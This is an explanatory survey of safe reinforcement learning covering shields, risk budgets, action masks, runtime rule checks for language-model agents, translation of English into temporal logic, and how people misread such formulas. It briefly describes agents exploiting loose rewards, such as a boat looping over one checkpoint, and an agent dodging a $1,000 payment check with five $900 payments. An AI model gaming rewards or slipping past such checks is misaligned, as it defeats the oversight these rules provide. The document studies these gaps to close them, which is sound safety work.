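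Suppose the office robot is in a corridor of six cells, with the potted plant in cell 6. Someone has waxed cells 4 and 5. On a waxed cell, any action may go as intended or make the robot slip one cell to the right instead. The robot can move left, stay or move right, and it must never touch the plant. The table shows where it may end up:

| Cell | Left | Stay | Right | Actions the shield allows |
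|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | all |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | all |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | left, stay |
| 4 (waxed) | 3 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 | none |
| 5 (waxed) | 4 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 6 | none |

The calculation works backwards from the plant in cell 6. In cell 5 every action may end in cell 6, so cell 5 is unsafe. In cell 4 every action may end in cell 5, so cell 4 is unsafe too. In cell 3 the robot can still go left or stay, so the calculation stops there. Cells 1 to 3 form the winning region W, and the shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in W. It therefore blocks the step from cell 3 to cell 4, although the plant is two cells beyond cell 4.

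If the rule depends on earlier steps, the game contains a copy of each cell for every state of the rule's automaton. In Alshiekh and colleagues' 9 by 9 grid, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the shield may let it wait at first and then force it to leave.

The shield in their water tank example uses both memory and lookahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and a valve that has just opened or closed must stay that way for three seconds. With the valve open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second, or 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rule and the model, so nobody has to work it out by hand.

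Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could make that action lead to a violation. Both proofs assume that the agent starts in the winning region and that the model is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do.

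If the designer leaves the wax out of the model, the shield will let the robot move into cell 4. If the model instead allowed for wax anywhere in the corridor, the calculation would remove every cell and no shield would exist. The method also covers only rules whose violation shows after finitely many steps, so it can keep the robot away from the plant but cannot make it deliver coffee.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can wait for the agent to choose an action and replace it if it is forbidden. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalise the agent for the rejected choice or assign that choice the reward the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the agent stops proposing forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

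In a simulated car, an unshielded agent still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. The shield read the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator, so the experiment didn't test it with faulty sensors.

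### Putting a limit on risk

If the robot has to fetch something from cell 4, a shield that tolerates no risk makes the task impossible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a probabilistic model and aims for safety with high probability. In their tests with Pac-Man and service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn than unshielded agents.

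Suppose the robot slips on 10% of its actions on wax. From cell 4, the safest behaviour is to keep moving left. If x₄ and x₅ are the probabilities of eventually hitting the plant from cells 4 and 5, then

x₄ = 0.1 x₅ and x₅ = 0.1 + 0.9 x₄

which gives x₄ ≈ 1.1% and x₅ ≈ 11%. A shield that allows every action with a risk of at most 5% would now let the robot enter cell 4 but not continue to cell 5.

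This does not limit the total risk to 5%. A robot that goes from cell 3 to cell 4 and back 100 times takes an acceptable risk each time, but has a 67% chance of hitting the plant at some point. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee a limit on total risk.

They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to room A or room B, each with a plant, and the user accepts a 50% chance of a broken plant. A policy that breaks the plant only in room A is acceptable, and so is one that breaks it only in room B. But the shield's decisions depend only on the room the robot is in. If it allows both policies, it must also allow one that breaks the plant in both rooms, and that policy breaks a plant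 every time.

The design of a safe shield therefore depends on what is assumed about the paths it does not observe. Under the worst-case assumption, the shield in practice blocks the same actions as one that tolerates no risk. It blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions under the best-case assumption, and its guarantees are weaker. Heck and colleagues also build shields step by step from recorded histories, adding permissions as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields are safe and much more permissive, but they can need many histories.

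Another approach is to treat risk as a budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the remaining budget in the agent's state, and with each action the agent also decides how to divide that budget among the possible next states. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler scheme with two policies. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. When the task policy proposes an action at step t, the shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy forever. If this probability is below the step's share of the budget, εₜ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The shares add up to at most the total budget, ε.

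When both methods had an exact model, Goodall and Belardinelli's agents earned more reward in all four test environments, and both methods met the safety limits to within measurement error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in reward to the fact that the 2025 method gives the agent more choices.

Their first theorem states that if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε, then the shielded agent's total risk is at most ε. The proof adds up each step's share of the risk limit but omits the risk of steps on which the backup policy acts because every option exceeds the share. Suppose the limit is 10%, with 5% each for the first two steps. The robot's first move carries an unavoidable risk of 9%, so the backup policy takes over. If that move succeeds, the task policy proposes a shortcut with a risk of 4%, and the shield accepts it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04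 ≈ 12.6%, which exceeds the limit even though the backup policy alone would have stayed at 9%. The total risk is instead bounded by the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the shares. The two bounds are the same if the agent starts in a state where the backup policy carries no risk.

### Rules about the past

*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) needs no model of the environment. The designer writes one formula for each action, and the agent may take the action only while its formula is true of the history so far. The formulas use operators that refer to the past. "Yesterday φ" means that φ was true one step ago, and "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every step after it.

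One of their tests is a boat race in which the agent should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. The agent earns 3 points for reaching a checkpoint from the correct side and loses 1 for every step, so it can maximise its reward by moving back and forth over the same checkpoint. The rule for moving west is

¬(north ∨ west) since (south ∨ east)

This rule requires the last checkpoint the boat passed to be the southern or the eastern one. Together with similar rules for the other directions, it prevents the boat from turning back. An ordinary Q-learning agent ended up making as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones, while the agent with the mask learned to complete laps.

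A single formula for the action *serve* covers the limits on snacks, drinks and alcohol for the robot waiter from the restraining-bolt experiments. The robot broke these limits a median of 164.5 times during training under the original bolt, whereas the mask prevents such violations by construction.

The program that checks these formulas needs only the current propositions and the truth values of each formula's parts one step earlier, however long the history is. The agent receives these truth values along with its own features, and Varricchione and colleagues prove that it can then learn the best policy among those that obey the mask. Building a shield, by contrast, can take time doubly exponential in the length of the rule.

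In the waxed corridor, however, a mask cannot turn "never touch the plant" into the right restriction. Forbidding the robot to move right in cell 5, next to the plant, is not enough, because it could still enter cell 5, where staying or moving left may also take it into the plant. The correct restriction is "never move right in cell 3", which cannot be inferred from the history, so someone who understands how the wax affects the robot has to work it out and write it down. Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks can restrict actions exactly as any shield does, but only if the formulas refer to the state of the shield's model, so the designer still needs that model.

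Their own version of the water tank shows how easily a hand-written mask goes wrong. They reuse the shield's numbers, allowing *open* if the level is at most 93 and the valve is already open or has been closed for three seconds. They allow *close* if the level is at least 4 and the valve is already closed or has been open for three seconds. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. *Open* is now forbidden because the level is above 93, and *close* is forbidden because the valve has been open for only one second. If these are the agent's only actions, it has none left. In the shield, the limit of 93 applied to opening a closed valve, not to keeping an open one open. The theory assumes that some action is always available but includes no check that the formulas guarantee one.

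### Looking ahead in a learned model

If nobody can supply a model or work out the restrictions by hand, the agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions. RECREG has a version that estimates transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action, and another that directly learns the probability of a violation without a model. The results for a small Pac-Man game, with a target of 99% of episodes without a violation, show what the missing knowledge costs:

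| Information available to the shield | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 0.99 | 39.6% |
| learned probability of a violation | 0.91 | 89.4% |
| model estimated from counts | 0.06 | 98.4% |
| exact model | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The agent with the estimated model came close to the target but achieved almost nothing in the game. Each of the two learning versions fell below its target in four of the nine test settings, though some of these shortfalls were within the margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfalls to the difficulty of estimating and exploring larger environments.

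Their guarantee for the estimated model requires the agent to try every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, up to a constant factor. Here H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the tolerated error and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For the office with 108 cells and four actions, looking 30 steps ahead with ε′ and δ both at 1%, this comes to about 10 billion visits for each pair of cell and action. The formula describes the worst case, but it explains why nobody relies on it in practice.

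For games with images, the agent needs a neural network as its world model. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which simulates possible futures in the network's compressed representation of the world. Another part of the network predicts which of these simulated states break the rule. If the share of simulated futures that break the rule exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions. If it finds no safe one, the agent acts at random.

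A shield of this kind has to learn from the violations it should prevent. He and colleagues note that a poor model can label safe states as unsafe and vice versa. If the model starts by labelling everything unsafe, the shield can stop the agent from exploring, leaving the model without the data that would correct it. They therefore begin training with the shield off and turn it on only once the model's predictions of violations have stopped improving quickly. These early violations are harmless in a simulator but would be accidents on a physical robot.

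The shield may also check too few steps ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a robot that can see two cells ahead and is about to step onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid more than two cells away. Simulating more steps would reveal the vat, but prediction errors accumulate with every step. The paper's method, AMBS, therefore adds a learned estimate of the danger beyond the end of each simulation.

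The version of RECREG for images builds on AMBS and on DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns a world model. At each step, the shield simulates 512 futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the backup policy for 30 or 50 steps. If more than 1% of them contain a violation, the backup policy chooses the action instead. AMBS continues its simulations with the task policy, so it may intervene even when a later correction could still prevent the violation. RECREG can wait until the backup policy is about to lose its ability to keep the agent safe.

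Goodall and Belardinelli tested both methods in Seaquest with two separate rules. The first requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The second requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The augmented Lagrangian method in the table adjusts a penalty for violations during training and uses no shield.

| Method | Return, first rule | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Return, second rule | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
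|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a rule | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

The first rule largely describes good play, so even the agent without a rule seldom broke it. On the second rule, both shields reduced violations by more than 85% without lowering return. The adjusted penalty reduced them by a similar amount but lost most of the return. RECREG had a higher return than AMBS on both rules, but the difference could be due to chance because each method had only five training runs.

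Preventing violations reduced return more in Safety Gym, where simulated vehicles have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Compared with DreamerV3 alone, RECREG lowered the violation rate by 89% to 96%, depending on the task, but cut the return by 22% to 62%. AMBS had similar results. The adjusted penalty kept more of the return but allowed more violations.

None of these agents has a guaranteed limit on its total risk. The shield accepts a risk of up to 1% at every step, and a game of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the per-step limits can add up to 270, while a limit on a probability is meaningful only below 1. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing εₜ freely gives up the formal guarantee.

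Errors in the world model weaken it further. If the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most α at each step, its estimate of the risk over H steps can be off by as much as αH. Keeping the error below one percentage point over 30 steps would require every prediction, for every state and action, to be accurate to about 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can verify this for a neural network that predicts a video game from images.

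The number of simulations matters less than the accuracy of the model. Even with a perfect model, the general bound requires about 26,500 simulations to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, while the experiments used 512. But this bound is very conservative for rare events. If the true risk were 3%, a shield with 512 simulations would wrongly accept the action only about once in 500 times. More simulations would not help if the model is wrong, because they would all contain the same error.

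### Rules around language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by running code, calling programs or sending commands to a device, so software can check each action before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule consists of a triggering event, one or more conditions, and what should happen if the conditions hold. For example, a rule triggered by a financial transaction may require the user to confirm it if the amount exceeds a threshold. A rule can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. The developers implemented the language for agents that execute code, agents that act in a physical or simulated space, and self-driving vehicles, and tested it on three datasets.

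A condition on a single event is easy to get around, even unintentionally. If payments above $1,000 need confirmation, an agent that makes five payments of $900 never triggers the rule. Past-time formulas of the kind used in action masks can close some of these gaps. The rule "no payment since the last approval", written as

¬payment since approval

allows one payment for each approval, whatever the amounts. Checking it requires no model of the agent or of the world, only a record of events. Such records are often more reliable than a camera's labels, because the software that carries out a payment knows that it did so. A condition such as "this message reveals private information" is a different matter, since another model may have to judge it.

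These checks share the main limitation of masks. The rules may allow an agent to delete an old backup and then to change the database, but if the change fails, the database can't be restored. To block the deletion in time, the software would have to predict that failure, just as the mask in the corridor would have to predict the wax.

### When every action breaks a rule

Suppose the owner switches the robot on in cell 5, where it may slip into the plant whatever it does. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues gives no guarantee here, because the robot starts outside the winning region. It also gives no guarantee if the real environment does something that the model excludes. The game counts that case as a win for the agent, since a shield can only give guarantees for the environment its designer described.

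Other shields have a fallback. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows actions that keep the agent safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a chosen probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one. In cell 5 this means moving left, which has a risk of 11%, compared with 20% for staying and 100% for moving right. RECREG's backup policy would also move left. Latent shielding would pick an action at random, which is hard to justify when the risks differ this much. A check around a language-model agent can often stop the action and ask the user, though waiting may break a rule with a deadline.

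An agent trained with penalties needs no separate fallback, because it always compares the penalties for its options. This matters most when every option breaks a rule. Suppose the robot is sliding and can steer only into the plant or into a visitor. With a penalty of 10 for the plant and 1,000 for the visitor, it learns to hit the plant. RECREG's backup policy is trained with a penalty of 1 for any violation, so if one automaton covers both rules, the policy doesn't learn to hit the plant rather than the visitor.

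Penalties also continue to guide the agent after a violation, as with the merchant that unloads its goods when bandits attack. In RECREG's theory, a broken rule stays broken, so every later action has a violation probability of 1 and the backup policy cannot reduce it. If the agent should then limit the damage, the designer must write that duty as a separate rule with its own automaton.

Since a penalised agent may still break a rule for a large enough reward, some methods combine penalties with a shield. He and colleagues give the agent a negative reward whenever the shield or the environment detects a violation, so that the policy needs fewer corrections over time. Penalties computed from a ranking of norms, as in the merchant experiments, could also guide the agent when no compliant action is available. The designer would then have to rank the violations in advance, including those the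 shield was meant to prevent.

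## From ordinary language to formulas, and whether people can read them

In nearly every experiment so far, an expert wrote the formula, reward machine or plan. Most users would rather give an instruction in English. A language model can translate the instruction, but users then have to trust the translation or check it, which requires being able to read it.

### From a sentence to a reward machine

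*RM-VLM* uses pretrained models for two jobs that an expert would normally do. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machine, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, decides which propositions are true in each camera image. The Imperial College London researchers used Gemma-4-31B for both jobs.

The language model receives a description of the scene and of all the tasks in it, and lists the propositions that the tasks need. For each task, it then writes a reward machine as a list of transitions. The prompt includes an instruction to write a separate small machine for each part of the task that the agent can do independently. A program then combines these into one machine.

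One task is "Open both the drawer and the window", which the agent can do in either order. If each small machine has three states, for locked, unlocked and open, the combined machine has nine states and needs transitions for every order. The language model failed all ten attempts at this task when asked for the whole machine at once, but succeeded in all ten when it wrote small machines. Over twelve tasks with ten attempts each, it wrote 87 of 120 machines correctly in one piece and all 120 correctly in parts. These figures are for propositions supplied by an expert. With propositions it chose itself, the model got 114 out of 120 right.

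A machine counted as correct if the minimal label sequences that completed the task, up to length 15, were the same as those for an expert's machine. The six failures were malformed machines, such as ones in which two transitions applied at once. If one transition requires a red object and another requires a box, a red box triggers both. A program can detect such errors before training starts.

These tasks are clearly worded, and the designer had already settled some questions of meaning in the prompts, such as what "then" means in each environment. In one environment, the agent has to "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", and the prompt tells the model to treat any pickup out of order as a failure. The prompt for another environment with a similar task has no such instruction.

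### From images to propositions

The vision-language model labels the images by answering one question per proposition, such as whether the window is fully open. For each question, it sees one example image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. A small neural network learns to reproduce the answers, because querying the large model at every step would take too much compute.

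The researchers tested the method in three environments. In a grid world, the agent visits coloured circles and triangles. In a simulated workspace, a robot arm handles a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. In a 3D room, the agent picks up balls and boxes but sees only what is in front of it. There, the vision-language model has to find the moment when each object disappears, and the question includes a warning that an object out of view has not necessarily gone.

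For each task, the agent learned a policy from recorded episodes. The table compares its success rates with those of the best method without a reward machine. The methods without one either imitated the recordings or used the vision-language model to judge the progress or success of the whole task.

| Environment and task | Best method without a reward machine | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with correct labels |
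|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green and blue triangle in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: all six objects, red before blue before green | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot arm: close drawer and window, then lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Robot arm: put the cube in the drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Room: red, green and blue box in order | 21% | 74% | 75% |
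| Room: red, blue and green ball in order, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |
| Room: a ball, a box, another ball | 44% | 93% | 93% |

Experts wrote the reward machines and propositions used to train these agents, so the success rates reflect errors in perception but not errors in translating English. The paper does not test the whole process, from an English sentence to a trained agent.

Perception clearly caused failures in only one task, closing and locking the drawer and window. The vision-language model judged whether the drawer was open with 75% accuracy, and whether the window was open with 59% accuracy. The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been 64% accurate. The agent could still open both reliably, because it uses facts such as "a locked drawer cannot open" when it updates its belief about the machine's state. With the same labels, a different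 learning algorithm raised the success rate for closing and locking to 92%, but it did worse on the tasks with the cube.

In the room, the labels were almost perfect, and correcting the remaining errors would hardly have helped. The agent therefore failed to collect three balls in 44% of episodes mostly because it had not learned the task well, even though its reward machine was correct.

### How often translations into formulas are correct

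The six faulty reward machines were easy to detect, but a formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) wrote well-formed formulas for 93.7% of its test sentences, but only 27.8% of its outputs were equivalent to the reference formula. 86.2% of the outputs passed automatic checks that the formula was well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at least 58% passed every check and still had the wrong meaning.

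GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, got at most 15.4% of the same sentences right, even with five worked examples. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that language models translated instructions less well when the formula was larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators or needed a larger automaton. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. The task of opening the drawer and the window fits this pattern, since its seven-word instruction needs a fairly large automaton.

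Another way to judge a translation is to test it on example traces. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides a benchmark with traces that should satisfy each formula and traces that should not. Accuracy fell sharply when the translators also had to connect an instruction's words to the right propositions. Testing on traces is less strict than testing for equivalence, because two formulas can agree on every example and differ on some other trace.

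Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use a small classifier that chooses among fixed answers, which suggests that generating a formula word by word may not be necessary. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the classifier determines whether the robot must visit a place, whether it must avoid one, and which places these are. A program then assembles the answers into a formula that is always well formed. For nested instructions, a second version builds the formula from the outside in, choosing the operators and propositions at each level.

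Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the reference formula. On three benchmarks, their translators were at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally. On one of them, the new Mine Rover benchmark, the translators made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model and used about a tenth of the time and energy. The classifier has 421 million parameters and can run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough to put on a robot.

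A language model gets more feedback on its mistakes when it writes symbolic models for a planner than when it writes temporal-logic formulas. The planner can report errors, and the agent's own attempts can reveal wrong preconditions, as in SCALAR. But a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message, and an agent that satisfies it gets the full reward.

### Two meanings of "until"

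Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Suppose a user tells a robot, "Don't enter the lab until the light is green." The most literal translation is

¬lab U green

By the definition of "until", this formula requires the light to turn green at some point. A user who only wants to keep the robot out while the light is red needs the weaker formula

(¬lab U green) ∨ G ¬lab

which is also true if the robot never enters. The last trace in the table separates the two:

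| Trace | What happens | ¬lab U green | Weaker formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| { }, {green}, {lab} | the light turns green, then the robot enters | true | true |
| { }, {lab}, {green} | the robot enters too early | false | false |
| { }, { }, { } | the light stays red and the robot stays out | false | true |

The automata for the two formulas have the same three states ("waiting", "light has been green" and "entered too early") and the same transitions, and differ only in whether "waiting" is an accepting state. Suppose a restraining bolt gives a reward at every accepting step. With the weaker formula, the robot is rewarded from the start for staying outside. With the stronger one, it gets no reward until the light turns green, so it has a reason to press the button that controls the light, if it can.

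Both formulas still let the robot enter if the light turns green and then red again, which the user may not want. To allow entry only while the light is green, the user could write G((¬lab ∧ X lab) → X green), which requires a green light whenever the robot goes from outside to inside.

The same choice arises in an example by Schön and colleagues, which tells a robot that comes to street 5 to keep out of parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. Their translation is

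G(street5 → (¬parking2 U house4))

so a robot that passes through street 5 must go to house 4 at some point. A user who only wanted to keep it out of the parking lot has accidentally given it an errand. If this is the reference formula, a test of equivalence would mark the weaker translation as wrong, although many people would accept it. Asking the user which one they meant would help, but Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work without asking for clarification.

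### Mistakes in reading and writing formulas

Showing the user the formula may not solve this problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that many people misread "until" in exactly this way. They began their research after a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. They surveyed students in a logic course at a US university and researchers who had used LTL before.

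The participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether given traces satisfied given formulas. Most questions concerned simple scenes, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later used similar questions to study LTLf. One of them was De Giacomo, who had helped to develop both LTLf and the restraining bolt. Their participants included UK students on a course about LTLf and researchers connected with a symposium on finite-trace logics. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both papers:

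| Participants | Logic | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 US logic students | LTL | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | LTL | – | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US logic students, thinking aloud | LTL | – | 24% | 47% |
| 22 UK students | mainly LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students | mainly LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers | mainly LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
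| 31 US beginners, before a lecture on LTL | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 US beginners, after the lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

In every group, writing formulas was harder than describing them, and judging a single trace was easiest where the table reports it. The groups can't be ranked fairly from this table, because the questions differed and many of the symposium researchers had only 15 minutes.

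The most common mistake in writing LTL was to leave out "always". A person who wants the light to be green whenever the robot is in the lab might write lab → green, which applies only to the first instant. The correct formula is G(lab → green).

The main problem with "until" was reading it. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud showed the mistaken belief that x U y can be true even if y never happens. Two of the 29 researchers made the same mistake. A user with this belief would approve ¬lab U green thinking it was the weaker rule, which doesn't require green to happen.

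Another misreading is that x must stop being true when y becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use the example "not(cookie) until homework-done" in *Eventually, Understanding*. On this reading, a child would have to eat the cookie the moment the homework is finished, and the robot would have to be in the lab when the light turns green. The formulas allow the cookie and the visit to the lab but don't require them.

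Even researchers had trouble with "exactly once". A common wrong answer for "Red is on exactly once" was

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This requires the red light to come on at some point and then stay off, but it allows earlier flashes. If the designer used the same form to require the robot waiter to serve a guest exactly one drink, the robot could serve five and then stop.

People also make mistakes specific to finite traces. In LTLf, the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires every red light to be followed by another one two steps later. A finite trace cannot satisfy this once the light has been red, so an agent can comply only by never turning the red light on. Seven answers described the formula but missed this consequence. People who learned LTL on infinite traces may need to learn separately what changes when an episode ends.

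### Predicting what a specification allows

A user who knows what each symbol means still has to work out what the whole rule allows an agent to do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 people could do this, most of whom had little experience with formal methods. The study used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the operators. For example, G[0,10](distance > 1) means that the distance must stay above 1 from time 0 to time 10.

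Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases and got extra pay for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, correct or not. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right.

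More experienced participants were somewhat more accurate, but the 13 people most familiar with formal methods were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Neither length nor nesting depth had a significant effect, though all the specifications were fairly short.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. None had tested this on people other than the authors. The 2023 results come from an artificial game in which participants had no software to help them, so the exact error rate may not apply to someone checking a robot at work. But the tendency to approve is a serious problem for language-model translation, because the user's main task there is to notice when a plausible formula is wrong.

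### Plain text, examples and training

Siu and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy, translating formulas into English, by showing participants each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only difficulty. The result also gives little reason to assume that drawing a reward machine as a diagram would be enough, although the study did not test one.

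In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they construct examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two also had to draw paths for the robot that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths to support an answer of "valid" or one losing path to support "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that didn't satisfy the specification.

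| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With fewer than 20 people per group and a single session, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the drawing took a lot of extra time.

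One reason may be that the examples confirmed what participants already believed. Three winning paths are weak evidence that every allowed path wins, but a single losing path proves the specification invalid. When a specification was invalid, participants who got it wrong had usually drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but had not found the bad behaviour it also allowed. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is also a sensible way to check a rule for a learning agent, which may find any allowed behaviour that brings more reward.

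Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could automatically find such cases, for example paths that only just satisfy the specification, and show them to the user. They did not test this.

Training and better notation may prevent some of the mistakes. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor that adapts its exercises to each learner's misconceptions. The 2022 survey led to changes in notation. One language used "after" for the "next" operator, and some students wrote "red after blue", as in ordinary English. The software accepted such formulas but gave them a different meaning. The course renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help, and the developers of the modelling language Alloy agreed to make this kind of formula an error.

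### Are logical specifications transparent?

A formula has an exact meaning, and software can test whether two formulas are equivalent or whether a trace satisfies one of them. There is no comparable way to inspect a rule in the weights of a neural network. In this sense, logical specifications are transparent to programs and, to a lesser extent, to people who have practised using them. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that ordinary users can read a specification and know what it will allow an agent to do.

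People make far fewer errors judging one trace than writing a formula, so a language model could propose several formulas and a program could look for traces on which they disagree. The program would run the automata of two formulas side by side and search for the shortest trace that exactly one of them accepts. For the lab, a single step with the light red and the robot outside is enough. The user would then only have to decide whether it is acceptable for the light to stay red and the robot never to go in.

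None of these experiments tested the procedure on users. The procedure would also fail if every proposed formula contained the same mistake, because no trace would then distinguish between them.

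## What formulas and rewards provably cannot deliver

Better labels, models and translations would prevent many of the failures described so far. Other limits would remain even if the formula meant exactly what the user wants, every label were correct and the learning algorithm were the best possible. These limits concern how much practice an agent needs, whether rewards can replace a formula, and which wishes a formula or a reward function can express.

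### When to stop training

In learning theory, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee would let a user know in advance how much training is enough. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. There must then be a number of samples N after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows them before training.

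In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an algorithm can offer this guarantee for an LTL formula in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H labels always settle whether it is true. "Coffee within 20 steps" is finitary, but F coffee and G ¬plant are not, because the robot could get its first coffee or break the plant after any number of steps.

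Using finite traces does not avoid the problem by itself. If an episode can last any number of steps, F coffee still has no fixed H. Limiting episode length does help. In the coffee task of Parac and colleagues, for example, every formula is settled after 500 steps. But the agent then learns to deliver coffee within 500 steps, which is a different requirement from delivering it eventually.

### Two buttons and a rare event

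The proof uses pairs of environments that differ in one rare event. For example, a robot in a hall can only press a left or a right button. One button takes it to the office with a small probability p, and the other drops it into a cellar with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens. The robot can't leave the office or the cellar once it gets there. The two buildings in the pair differ only in which button leads to the office.

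The formula is F office. A robot that always presses the good button is certain to satisfy it, however small p is, because it can keep pressing until a press works. But with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, none of the N presses during training has any effect, and the algorithm then cannot determine which building the robot is in.

Whatever policy it returns, the policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. When a press finally takes effect, the same button leads to the office in one building and to the cellar in the other. For any ε below 1/2, the policy can therefore be good enough in only one of them. So in at least one building, the algorithm fails at least half of the time when training has revealed nothing. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

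N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 10%, this is at least 161 presses if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is enough for every building.

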